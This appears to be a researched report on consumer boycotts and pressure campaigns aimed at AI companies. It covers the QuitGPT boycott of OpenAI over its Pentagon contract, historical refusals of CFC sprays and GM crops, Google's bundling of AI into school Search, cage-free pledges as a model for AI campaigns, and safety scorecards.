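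The effect on use was much smaller. The number of daily US users of the ChatGPT app fell 13 per cent on Saturday and another 5 per cent on Sunday, but was only 2 per cent lower than the previous week. Visits to ChatGPT's website fell more, by 17 per cent from the previous week. Worldwide, daily users of the app rose 3 per cent on Monday.

A large percentage rise in uninstalls can have little effect on use because few people delete an app on a normal day. If one user in a thousand usually does so, a 295 per cent rise means about four in a thousand do. Sensor Tower did not publish the number of uninstalls. Deleting the app also does not by itself cancel a paid plan.

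Claude gained from the dispute, although nobody knows exactly how much. Its US downloads rose 37 per cent on the Friday and 51 per cent on the Saturday, when it reached first place in the App Store. In-app subscription revenue rose 28 and 25 per cent on the same two days. However, Claude started from a small base, and ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times larger.

Apptopia, another company that tracks apps, attributes Claude's success largely to product improvements and app-install advertising. Its *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) shows that Claude had been gaining since late January and was keeping far more of its users than in the previous August. Sensor Tower's rankings support part of this. Claude was 124th in the App Store on 28 January and had climbed most of the way to the top by 22 February, before the dispute peaked.

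But Apptopia's usage figures stop at the end of February, one day after OpenAI announced the contract, so they are weak evidence about the boycott's effect. The daily figures also suggest that Claude had both a long rise due to a better product and a sudden jump due to politics.

### Why OpenAI amended the contract

On Monday 2 March Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement, and then published the message. Altman had approached the Pentagon to rework the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop: OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*. Under the new wording, the Pentagon would not intentionally use OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

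Most importantly, the amendment extended the contract's restrictions to data that the government can buy from commercial brokers, such as location records, browsing histories and financial data. The original contract had mentioned only "private information", which left open the use of such data. Altman also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use OpenAI's services under the contract without a further modification.

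QuitGPT's organisers treat this episode as evidence that public pressure works. The timing is suggestive, since OpenAI reopened the agreement three days after announcing it, during an unusual surge in uninstalls. Altman admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". That is a concern about reputation, and King's research found that boycotts usually succeed through their effect on a company's reputation.

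But there are other plausible causes, and the strongest is pressure from OpenAI's own staff. Many of them had signed the open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at the company, wrote in a post that drew nearly 500,000 views that he doubted the deal was worth it. Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026) reports that some of the company's messages that weekend seemed designed to calm employees. Altman also shared his Monday admission with employees before making it public.

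Outside critics had questioned whether the original terms protected civil liberties, and the amendment fits their objections better than it fits QuitGPT's demands. It covered commercially purchased data, a legal grey area on which Anthropic had reportedly sought similar guarantees (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). It did not address political donations, the campaign's original grievance. Even if the boycott helped persuade OpenAI to renegotiate, the amendment's details probably came from people who had studied the contract.

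The concession was also easy to make. OpenAI kept the contract, and a Pentagon official told Axios that the dispute had never been about mass surveillance. If that was the department's real view, it gave up little by agreeing to the new wording.

The boycott probably contributed by making the backlash bigger and more newsworthy. The evidence that lost subscriptions forced the change is much weaker. Few people who cancelled would have missed a monthly payment within three days. OpenAI might have feared heavier losses later, but it would have faced the same objections from staff and lawyers even if nobody had cancelled. Deciding between these explanations would require OpenAI's internal records from that weekend.

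Even if the boycott deserves all the credit for the amendment, its success was narrow. The amendment prohibited only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, and Nolan reports that legal experts doubted how enforceable the restrictions were. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the new wording a significant improvement but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons. Customers who left because of fears about surveillance got part of what they wanted. But the amendment did not change how OpenAI trained its models, tested them or protected them from theft, so it did nothing for people worried about losing control of a future model.

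### What the cancellations were worth

The lost-revenue formula, R × s × b, roughly estimates the revenue at stake. At its first-quarter rate, OpenAI's yearly revenue (R) was $22.8 billion, and the consumer share (s) was 0.6, or $13.7 billion. The share of consumer spending that OpenAI lost (b) is unknown.

In *Raving Against the Machine*, a May interview with the whistleblower support group Psst.org, QuitGPT's organisers estimated that they had caused more than 200,000 cancellations. The introduction to the interview gives the figure as over four million. The organisers said that about 4.5 million people had joined the campaign through social media and a petition, so by their own estimate only about one participant in 22 cancelled because of it.

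The table compares the organisers' estimate with the extreme assumption that all 2.5 million actions in early March were cancellations of paid plans. Both calculations are based on the assumptions that everyone had a $20 monthly plan and stayed away for a year, and that 80 per cent of the money went to rival developers.

| | 200,000 cancellations | 2.5 million cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's yearly loss | $48 million | $600 million |
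| Share of consumer revenue (b) | 0.35% | 4.4% |
| Share of total revenue | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Yearly loss to the whole industry | $9.6 million | $120 million |

The 2.5 million figure is certainly too high, because it included people who had only shared a message or made a pledge. The 200,000 figure could be too high or too low, since some of those people might have cancelled anyway and other people may have left without telling the campaign.

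For comparison, Bregman mentions a $200 million Pentagon contract that OpenAI had already won. If the new agreement was worth about the same, about 830,000 people would have had to give up a $20-a-month plan for a year to offset that revenue. With 200,000 cancellations, abandoning the Pentagon would have cost OpenAI more than the boycott did. Changing the wording cost very little, so a company that cared only about money could reasonably have amended the contract and kept it, as OpenAI did.

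Even after that change, OpenAI had no guarantee that its customers would return. The organisers continued the boycott and said they would stop only when executives ended their political donations and the company refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons.

The organisers also claim to have reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so no market price could confirm this. The figure equals about $31 for each dollar of lost yearly revenue, which is close to the ratio of OpenAI's valuation to its revenue later in the year. It therefore assumes that the subscribers would never return and investors would notice they had gone.

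### ChatGPT and the campaign after March

ChatGPT continued to grow, from more than 900 million weekly users in early March, according to Fox 4, to 1.2 billion by November. OpenAI's consumer revenue also grew. Bregman had called the company "genuinely fragile" because of its falling market share and an expected loss of $14 billion in 2026, but investors kept covering its losses.

ChatGPT uninstalls in March were 413 per cent higher than a year earlier, as Futurism reported from Sensor Tower's data, and in April they were still 132 per cent higher. The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing* reports that growth in monthly users fell from 168 per cent in January to 78 per cent in April.

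Much of the April increase in uninstalls reflects ChatGPT's growth in users. It had 78 per cent more users than a year before, so uninstalls would have risen by 78 per cent even if each user had been no more likely to leave. Uninstalls per user were only about 30 per cent higher. The March figure is too large for user growth to explain, which suggests a strong reaction to the contract that had mostly faded by April.

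Slower growth is also normal for a product that already has hundreds of millions of users, and ChatGPT was losing market share before the contract. Its share of daily users among the seven leading chatbot apps in the US fell from 57 per cent in August 2025 to 42 per cent in February 2026, according to Apptopia. Google's Gemini gained the most. But ChatGPT's continued growth does not rule out a lasting effect from the boycott, because it might have grown faster otherwise. A study like the one on Tesla could test this by comparing ChatGPT use in places that reacted differently to the contract.

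The campaign outlasted the surge in uninstalls. It protested outside OpenAI's headquarters on 3 March and later recruited student organisers at several universities. At the University of Edinburgh, one supporter collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth more than $1 million a year. Cancelling it would cost OpenAI as much revenue as losing more than 4,000 subscribers on $20-a-month plans. Caswell (2026) reports in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* that the campaign was still urging people to delete ChatGPT in June, as OpenAI considered selling shares to the public.

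QuitGPT's organisers then turned to elections. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* describes a coalition of more than 50 groups that asks politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future, a Brockman-backed political fund that opposes AI regulation. This campaign no longer depends on people cancelling their subscriptions, but it may matter more for the safety of frontier models than the contract amendment did. If the coalition makes the fund's support a liability for candidates, legislators may find it easier to vote for rules on developers.

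QuitGPT's website recommended Claude, Gemini and smaller alternatives, and the campaign never asked people to give up AI, so some of the money that left OpenAI probably went to other frontier developers. In September 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a more radical step, a public boycott of all generative AI. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) argues that the leading AI companies are knowingly doing something dangerous and irreversible without the public's consent, and have no serious plan for managing the risks.

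## Refusing a technology altogether: aerosols, genetically modified food and AI

Unlike QuitGPT, Gary Marcus's proposed boycott of all generative AI would not send users to rival developers. But it would be harder on participants, because they would need a substitute from outside the industry, which may be much worse than a rival chatbot.

People who want to avoid generative AI also have to know which of their everyday services contain it, which is harder than looking for the name of a single company such as OpenAI.

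Buyers have refused whole kinds of product before. In the 1970s Americans turned away from spray cans that contained ozone-destroying gases, and in the 1990s European supermarkets dropped genetically modified ingredients. Both refusals worked for uses that buyers could see and replace, but the same technologies spread out of buyers' sight.

### Spray cans and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once used to push deodorant out of cans, cool refrigerators and puff up plastic foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer. That November the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned for an immediate US ban on CFC spray cans, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers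 Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975).

The federal consumer safety agency turned the group down in July 1975 for lack of evidence. Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest maker of aerosol sprays, had already announced in June that it would stop using CFCs, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*. The company, now called SC Johnson, says an industry executive argued that it should wait for a longer study.

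Before the federal ban, US releases of fluorocarbon gases from aerosols fell 41 per cent, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). Many manufacturers had already switched to other propellants or to mechanical pumps.

Shoppers probably deserve only part of the credit. The figures measure gas rather than purchases, so they combine the effects of people switching to roll-on deodorant and companies changing what was in the can. Companies could also expect regulation, since Oregon banned CFC sprays in the same month that Johnson Wax acted, and federal agencies proposed a national phase-out in October 1976.

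The agencies ordered the phase-out in March 1978. From 15 October that year, chemical companies could no longer make CFCs for most sprays, and from 15 December manufacturers could no longer fill cans with them. Shipments between states had to stop the following April. The order exempted some essential products, such as medical inhalers.

Giving up CFC sprays was easy because a pump or another propellant did much the same job. Johnson Wax could change the propellant and keep its customers, while DuPont and the other chemical companies that made CFCs lost sales. The companies that profited most from CFCs therefore did not decide whether sprays would keep using them.

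Other uses kept growing. The table shows combined international sales of the two main CFCs, from UNFCCC's *CFC-11 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002) and *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002). Figures are rounded and in thousands of tonnes.

| Year | Aerosols | All other uses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 432 | 318 | 751 |
| 1978 | 307 | 374 | 681 |
| 1982 | 208 | 391 | 599 |
| 1987 | 225 | 582 | 807 |
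| 1990 | 49 | 415 | 464 |
| 2000 | 2 | 33 | 34 |

Between 1976 and 1987, yearly sales of CFCs for aerosols fell by 208,000 tonnes, while sales for all other uses rose by 264,000 tonnes. Sales for foam multiplied by 2.6, and sales for refrigeration and air conditioning rose 59 per cent. Sales for aerosols also rose slowly after 1982, presumably because the American ban did not apply in other countries.

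The refusal of spray cans still did some good, though it could only delay the problem. Demand for refrigerators and foam would probably have grown anyway, and if aerosol sales had stayed at their 1976 level, total sales in 1987 would have been about a million tonnes instead of 807,000.

A family buying a refrigerator in 1980 could not see the CFCs sealed inside it and had no good alternative. In *Technical Options for Reducing Chlorofluorocarbon Emissions*, Mooz, Dole and colleagues (1982) examined about 100 ways to cut emissions from uses other than aerosols. Only nine seemed feasible without serious nationwide economic effects.

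In 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that limited the production and consumption of CFCs whatever their use. By 2000, sales of the two gases were 96 per cent below their 1987 level. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes how chemical companies at first opposed binding international rules, then came to support them and raced to sell substitutes. Shoppers had relied on existing substitutes, but the treaty gave companies a reason to develop new ones.

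The earlier American refusal of aerosols made the treaty slightly harder for the United States to meet. Pacific Northwest Laboratory pointed out in a report for the US energy secretary that other countries could make their first cuts simply by restricting aerosols, but Americans had already used that option.

### Genetically modified food

Genetically modified crops carry genes that scientists have inserted or altered, often so that the plant resists insects or survives a weedkiller. Most of the early ones helped farmers but offered shoppers little, so shops could drop them without disappointing customers. One exception was a purée made from modified tomatoes, which the British supermarkets Sainsbury's and Safeway sold from 1996. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and it sold well until public opinion turned against modified food.

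In 1998 the British frozen-food chain Iceland removed genetically modified ingredients from its own-brand products. Britain's other big supermarkets followed within about two years. A handful of chains sold most of the country's groceries, so a few purchasing managers could refuse modified ingredients on behalf of tens of millions of people. Unmodified soya added little to the price of a biscuit, and a chain that kept using modified ingredients risked losing worried customers to a rival.

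European law also helped. From 1998 the European Union required labels on many foods containing modified maize or soya, and for several years around the turn of the century its members approved no new modified crops. The supermarkets' refusal was therefore only partly a result of market pressure, since regulation made the product visible and limited its supply.

The United States required no such labels, but a few large buyers still helped to stop Monsanto's NewLeaf potato, which made its own insecticide against the Colorado potato beetle. Monsanto began selling it in the mid-1990s. Fast-food chains and their chip suppliers buy a large share of American potatoes, and around 2000 several of them told farmers they did not want modified ones. Farmers had little reason to plant a potato they might not sell, and Monsanto withdrew NewLeaf in 2001.

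Even before buyers refused it, the genetically modified potato had never covered more than a small part of American potato land, and farmers could buy a new insecticide that also controlled the beetle. The buyers' refusal might not have stopped a more successful product.

Monsanto's herbicide-resistant wheat never reached the market. North American farmers export much of their wheat, and buyers in Japan and Europe warned that they would refuse modified grain. Grain handlers mix wheat from many farms, so farmers who never planted the new variety could have lost those customers too, and many farmers opposed it. Monsanto shelved the wheat in 2004, also citing a decline in spring wheat acreage.

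Meanwhile, modified maize and soya spread quickly. By 2004 American farmers were planting modified varieties on about 85 per cent of their soya land and nearly half of their maize land. Much of both crops goes into animal feed. Shoppers cannot tell what an animal ate, and EU law does not require labels on meat, milk or eggs from animals fed modified crops.

Modified feed was also harder to replace than a modified ingredient in a biscuit, because European farmers relied heavily on imported soya. Several British supermarkets had promised poultry raised on unmodified feed but dropped the promise in 2013, blaming a shortage of supplies.

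Buyers could stop the modified potato and wheat because a few companies bought these crops from farmers and sold them to the public, and those companies could easily switch to unmodified versions. Their success does not show that the crops were dangerous, and major scientific reviews have found that eating approved modified foods is no riskier than eating their ordinary equivalents. If the buyers who refuse AI are no better at judging risk, they could block a harmless use and accept a dangerous one.

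### What refusing AI would take

A chatbot is as easy to recognise as a spray can, but much other AI is hidden inside products, like the gas in a refrigerator. People can cancel ChatGPT and delete AI apps, but they cannot avoid AI completely, because it already runs inside search engines, email, banking, maps and phones, according to KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026). A customer who would object to a bank's use of AI may never find out about it.

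How easily people can replace AI depends on the task. Someone who refuses a chatbot can still write a letter by hand and lose only some time. But a freelance programmer who refuses AI may lose clients to competitors who work faster with it, and this disadvantage grows as more competitors adopt it. Shoppers who gave up CFC hair spray did not have this problem, because a pump spray was no less useful when other people kept using aerosols.

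Phone makers, app stores and office software companies could in principle refuse AI on behalf of all their customers, as British supermarkets refused genetically modified soya. But many of them have a financial stake in AI's success. Google and Microsoft develop models themselves, and Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic. The supermarkets earned nothing from Monsanto's seeds, so they could side with worried customers at little cost.

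Refusing to buy AI also does less to reduce its worst risks than refusing aerosols did to protect the ozone layer. Each can of CFC spray that people did not buy kept a little more gas out of the air. Some harms from AI, such as bad medical advice, also grow with use. But a developer can lose control of a model that nobody has bought, so refusing to buy reduces that danger only indirectly.

Even if many consumers refused to use AI, developers' revenue might not fall for long, because much of it comes from businesses. If people gave up chatbots while companies put more AI into their software, total spending on AI could keep rising, as total CFC sales did after CFC use in aerosols fell.

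### Google Search in American schools

Bundling, in which a company supplies one product only with another, makes refusal even harder. *Google Ties Search in Schools to Gemini* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Gmail user who complained that switching off Gmail's generative AI also removes older features, such as the automatic sorting of messages. In November 2026, American schools faced a similar choice over Google Search.

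In August, Google had switched on its Gemini chatbot for many pupils who used Google Classroom, its platform for schoolwork, according to ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026). School administrators could turn it off (Education Week, 2026). The country's two largest school districts went further. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI in public schools through eighth grade, when pupils are about 14, and Los Angeles introduced restrictions in September. Both districts still relied on Google Search for pupils' research.

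On 3 November Google announced that it would turn off both Gemini and Search on pupils' accounts unless administrators turned them on. Early reports suggested that schools would have to accept Gemini to keep Search. Google clarified later that day that administrators could enable the two separately, according to *Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains* (2026).

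But Search also includes generative AI. AI Overviews summarise information, and AI Mode lets people search by conversation. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* that schools will not be able to disable either feature under the new controls Google plans to introduce in early 2027. A school that wants no generative AI must therefore give up Google Search or find its own way to block these features.

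A school district might accept AI it does not want because the AI comes with a product it values. Suppose a district values ordinary Google Search at 100 points and the best alternative at 80, and thinks the AI answers do 15 points of harm. It would prefer Search without AI, but Google offers only the two together. The combination is worth 85 points, which still beats the alternative, so the district accepts it. The district would switch only if it thought the AI did more than 20 points of harm, or if the alternative's value rose above 85.

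A better search engine without AI could therefore strengthen the schools' bargaining position as much as a campaign against Google. Other search tools exist, but districts have to check their AI features, their privacy practices and whether they work with the schools' systems, according to *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?* (Ross, 2026). Bundling also makes popularity a poor guide to what people want. If the imaginary district kept Search, its pupils would count as users of AI search even though the district would have switched the AI off if it could.

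The Los Angeles school district has reportedly been using another company's app to block AI Overviews (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*). This protects pupils without waiting for Google to give in. However, it puts less pressure on Google than leaving would, because the district still uses Search. The app must also keep working as Google changes its product.

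Google presents the new policy as giving schools more control. It made the change after surveying administrators and teachers, according to CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (2026). Critics see it as an attempt to force AI on schools. Mamdani accused Google of using "monopoly power", and Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, accused it of holding districts "hostage". Jose Antonio Bowen, a consultant on classroom technology, suggested to Rogelberg that integrating AI also cuts Google's internal costs. This is plausible because maintaining a separate version of Search for schools would take extra work.

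The schools and their supporters may already have won a concession. Gemini had been on by default since August, and after months of complaints from parents and teachers, Google decided to turn it off by default. But Google did not agree to offer Search without AI, despite months of warnings from child-safety advocates. In July, Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, called the AI search features an "unacceptable risk" to children (Grabenstein, *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds*, 2026). Google disputed the assessment (eWeek, *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists*, 2026).

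Pressure on Google grew during November. Senator Edward Markey demanded that the company reverse its policy, according to CBS News' *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy* (2026). More than 540 Google employees and contractors then signed a petition asking the company to let schools use Search without AI, warning that schools might otherwise block its products altogether, according to Constantin's *Google staff push back on cutting off Search for schools* (2026). The dispute was still unresolved at the start of December.

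Leaving Google entirely would be difficult for many schools. Its operating system, ChromeOS, ran on 58 per cent of the laptops and tablets shipped to American schools in 2025, according to figures Constantin cites. Teachers who also use Google Classroom would have to move their assignments and learn a new system.

But Google has a lot to lose too. Schools introduce children to its products, and an internal presentation from 2020 described the benefit as "loyalty early, and potentially for life", according to Rogelberg. Google said at the time that the documents mischaracterised its work. Google may lose thousands of future customers if a district stops buying Chromebooks, but it loses little immediate revenue if the district gives up only Search, which schools do not pay for.

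Google plans to stop updating ChromeOS in 2034, so school districts that use it will have to choose another system by then. They could leave Google at that point, or refuse to buy its replacement unless it comes with a search engine whose AI they can turn off.

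## Campaigns that demand commitments from companies

In a pressure campaign, an organised group names a company, makes a specific demand and makes refusing more damaging until the company agrees. Unlike a boycott, it doesn't need many customers to change their habits, and it can work on a company whose products the campaigners have never bought. Campaigners may protest outside the company's offices, release undercover film, complain to its investors or press its business partners. *Tactics In Practice*, a review by the animal advocacy research group Faunalytics, reports that experienced campaigners regard pressure on business partners as one of the most dependable ways to overcome a stubborn refusal.

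Campaigners against cages for laying hens have the strongest record. They have won promises from thousands of companies, and companies kept most of the early ones. AI companies have also made promises, but campaigners had little to do with most of those promises, and the companies have weakened some of the most important ones.

### The cage-free record

A battery cage gives a hen less space than a sheet of paper. Groups such as The Humane League asked supermarkets, restaurants and food manufacturers to promise to buy only cage-free eggs by a set year. More than 2,750 companies have made this promise, according to *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025), an article for The Humane League. By July 2025, companies had met 92 per cent of the pledges due in 2024 or earlier.

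More than 1,000 pledges, about 40 per cent of the total, were due in 2025, more than in any other year. Faunalytics reports that by February 2026 companies had met only 64 per cent of all pledges due by the end of 2025, compared with 93 per cent of those with a 2024 deadline. The 64 per cent includes the older pledges, so companies must have met an even smaller share of those due in 2025. For example, if 1,000 pledges were due before 2025 and another 1,000 in 2025, and companies met 930 of the older ones, they would have needed to meet only 350 of the newer ones to reach 64 per cent overall.

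Some of these companies are just slow. Leading American restaurants and convenience stores took six and a half years on average to fulfil their pledges. Others seem to have changed their minds. The supermarket chain Kroger missed its 2025 deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* (2026), and The Humane League accuses six global brands, including Unilever and Aldi Süd, of backing out in *TELL CORPORATE EXECS*. Campaigners sometimes win a new commitment after a company breaks its first. Ahold Delhaize, which owns several American supermarket chains, abandoned its 2025 deadline but agreed to a new deadline of 2032 after another campaign.

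Campaigners check a pledge by reading the company's public reports, asking its suppliers or relying on an outside audit. A pledge counts as fulfilled once the company publicly announces that all its eggs are cage-free, so the fulfilment rate depends heavily on companies' honesty. The rate also counts companies instead of hens, which gives a small café chain as much weight as Kroger.

The share of hens kept outside cages is a better measure of the result. In the United States it rose from 6 per cent in 2015 to 46 per cent. That is a large increase, but one researcher had estimated that 75 per cent of hens would have to be cage-free by 2025 for companies to keep their promises.

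Campaigns don't account for all of the move to cage-free housing. Eleven American states now restrict battery cages, according to The Humane League's *Here Are the Food Manufacturers That Kept Their Word to Animals* (2026), and the European Union banned the barest cages from 2012. Researchers who followed 44 countries for 13 years tried to separate the effects of pledges and laws. Each new pledge was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in cage-free housing, or 3.5 points per 100 pledges. But companies may have found it easier to make pledges where farmers were already switching.

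The timing of the pledges is more direct evidence that campaigns worked. In 2018 the charity evaluator Founders Pledge found that many large companies made their pledges right after campaigners had targeted them, sometimes in joint press releases. The pledges also stopped while the campaigns were paused.

Shoppers seem to have played a small part in securing cage-free pledges. In one survey, 56 per cent of egg buyers did not know whether their supermarket had made one. In another study, 55 per cent of consumers would not pay extra for cage-free eggs. Companies probably made the pledges to end the bad publicity, since few customers would have left if they had refused.

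### Why eggs may be easier than AI

Some AI safety advocates, including a former cage-free campaigner, have suggested using the same methods on AI companies. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so campaigners would need to persuade only a few executives, without winning over most customers or waiting for a legislature to act. Once one developer agreed to a demand, campaigners could tell its rivals that the demand was practical. A public promise would also give journalists and employees something to hold the company to.

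The main objection is that cage-free campaigns worked because giving in was cheap. If cage-free eggs cost 20 per cent more, a food manufacturer that spends $500 million a year on ingredients, 1 per cent of it on eggs, would pay an extra $1 million a year to switch. A few months of bad publicity could easily cost more, and the company knows in advance roughly what switching will cost.

Animal advocates have had much less success with a more expensive demand. The Better Chicken Commitment asks companies to buy meat from chickens that have more space, grow more slowly and die more humanely. By February 2026, companies had met only 6 per cent of the pledges due by the end of 2025, and 76 per cent of the companies had not publicly reported any progress.

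Cost is probably a large part of the explanation. Chicken raised to this standard costs 6 to 22 per cent more to produce, about the same increase as for cage-free eggs. But eggs are a minor ingredient in many products, while chicken is the main ingredient at a fried chicken restaurant. The chicken campaign is also newer and asks for several changes at once, so cost may not explain the whole gap. In the Netherlands, the entire chicken industry has met an even higher standard, apparently because farmers, processors and shops made the change together, which makes an expensive demand easier to accept because competitors have to pay for it too.

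The cost of meeting a campaign's demands varies far more in AI than in food. Writing a safety report takes a developer only some staff time, but delaying a new model could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that fears falling behind permanently can't put any limit on the possible loss.

Competition may also give campaigners more power. If a few weeks matter that much, a company should fear a campaign that distracts its engineers or deters recruits. This argument works for small demands. A campaign that threatened two weeks of disruption might win a one-week delay for testing, but it could not win a six-month pause, which would harm the company more than the campaign would.

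AI campaigners also have a harder time saying exactly what they want. Anyone who visits a farm can see whether the hens are in cages, but a promise to "develop AI responsibly" could mean almost anything, which is one reason a company might be happy to make it. Even a demand for outside audits has to specify who does them, which models they cover, when they take place and what the auditors may publish.

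### What AI companies did with their promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. The government, not campaigners, asked for these promises, but they resemble what a campaign might win because they were public and carried no penalty for breaking them.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the commitments, using what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest with 13 per cent.

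The companies did best where a commitment also served their own interests. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to advertise the models. They did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights has a copy of the model. The average score on this commitment was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting threats from its own staff.

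These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero. Some companies also received credit for promises that barely applied to them, such as marking AI-generated images when they made no image models. The scores can't show whether the promises changed anything, because some companies may have been doing these things already. The White House set up no system for checking compliance. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state exactly what counts as success and require companies to publish evidence of it.

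A company can dispute even a fairly specific promise, as Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models and be open about how they did so. On 25 March 2025, it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to everyone without any information about safety testing. According to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, Google told a reporter that it had not published a model card (a short report on a model's abilities and safety) because the release was "experimental".

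On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought Google had broken its promises. Google published a model card a week later, 22 days after the release. That version did not mention outside testers. An update on 28 April mentioned them but did not name them, according to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*.

PauseAI's British members then emailed their MPs. In August, 60 parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The signatories asked the company to set a timeline for publishing safety reports on future models. According to TIME, Google DeepMind replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that its testers had included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. But the company also confirmed that it had given the institute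 the model only after releasing it.

The letter can't have caused Google to publish the model card, which had appeared four months earlier. The press criticism might have, although Google may already have planned to publish one when the experimental period ended. The letter was still useful, because it got Google to say when the institute had received the model. If Google's promise had specified a date, there would have been much less to argue about. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, so publication now depends less on promises.

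### Grading the companies

A scorecard lets campaigners compare companies without investigating each one themselves. The best-known one for AI is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, such as outside testing, whistleblowing policies and plans for controlling very powerful AI. The table shows the July 2026 grades and the overall grades from the previous edition.

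| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers how companies prepare for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It was also their biggest weakness in the previous edition, when they received only Ds and Fs for it, according to Fortune (2025).

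Small changes in these grades mean little. The institute added two indicators to the latest edition, on military use and major safety incidents, and a new member joined the panel. Reviewers also chose how much weight to give each indicator. OpenAI's grade might therefore have fallen from C+ to C without any change in its conduct. The reviewers relied mainly on public information and could not judge, for example, how much companies spend on protecting their model weights.

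There is no good evidence that the index has made any company safer. Meta improved and published a more detailed safety framework, which sets out how it will manage dangerous abilities. But four other companies also published or updated their frameworks in this period, and the Future of Life Institute notes that legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching. Only five of the nine companies answered its questionnaire. xAI did not, though it had answered for every earlier edition, so bad grades may discourage a company from cooperating.

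The index did help reveal that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their most important promises, which were to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system eroding before governments have built a durable replacement. As with the missed egg deadlines, companies backed down when keeping the promise was about to become expensive.

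A scorecard may still help others put pressure on companies. Wang and colleagues mention research on a similar ranking of technology and telecoms companies, which gave social movements clear and newsworthy information. But the AI index is less simple than the cage-free tracker. An executive who wants to move from D+ to C could make dozens of improvements, with no guarantee that the reviewers will reward any of them. Campaigners could solve this by picking one indicator and asking for one change.

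### Campaigns for a freeze

On 20 October 2026 protesters in 50 American cities and college campuses walked out to call for a freeze on AI development. The walkout was organised by Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and labour unions had founded that August. Its partners included the consumer group Public Citizen and National Nurses United, according to Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*. Boston 25 News reported that students in Boston planned to demand a national freeze and more public oversight (*Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development*, 2026).

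The walkout was widespread, but the known crowds were small. About two dozen people protested outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Dozens of students took part at the State University of New York at Purchase, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). If attendance had averaged 50 people across the 50 places, the total would have been 2,500.

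No frontier developer agreed to a freeze. In late November Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but it said the delay was to improve security and alignment. The pause was also far shorter and narrower than the protesters wanted. OpenAI had already faced a protest at its headquarters in March, during the QuitGPT boycott. A couple of dozen people protesting outside an office cost the company almost nothing, far less than the billions it could lose from a freeze.

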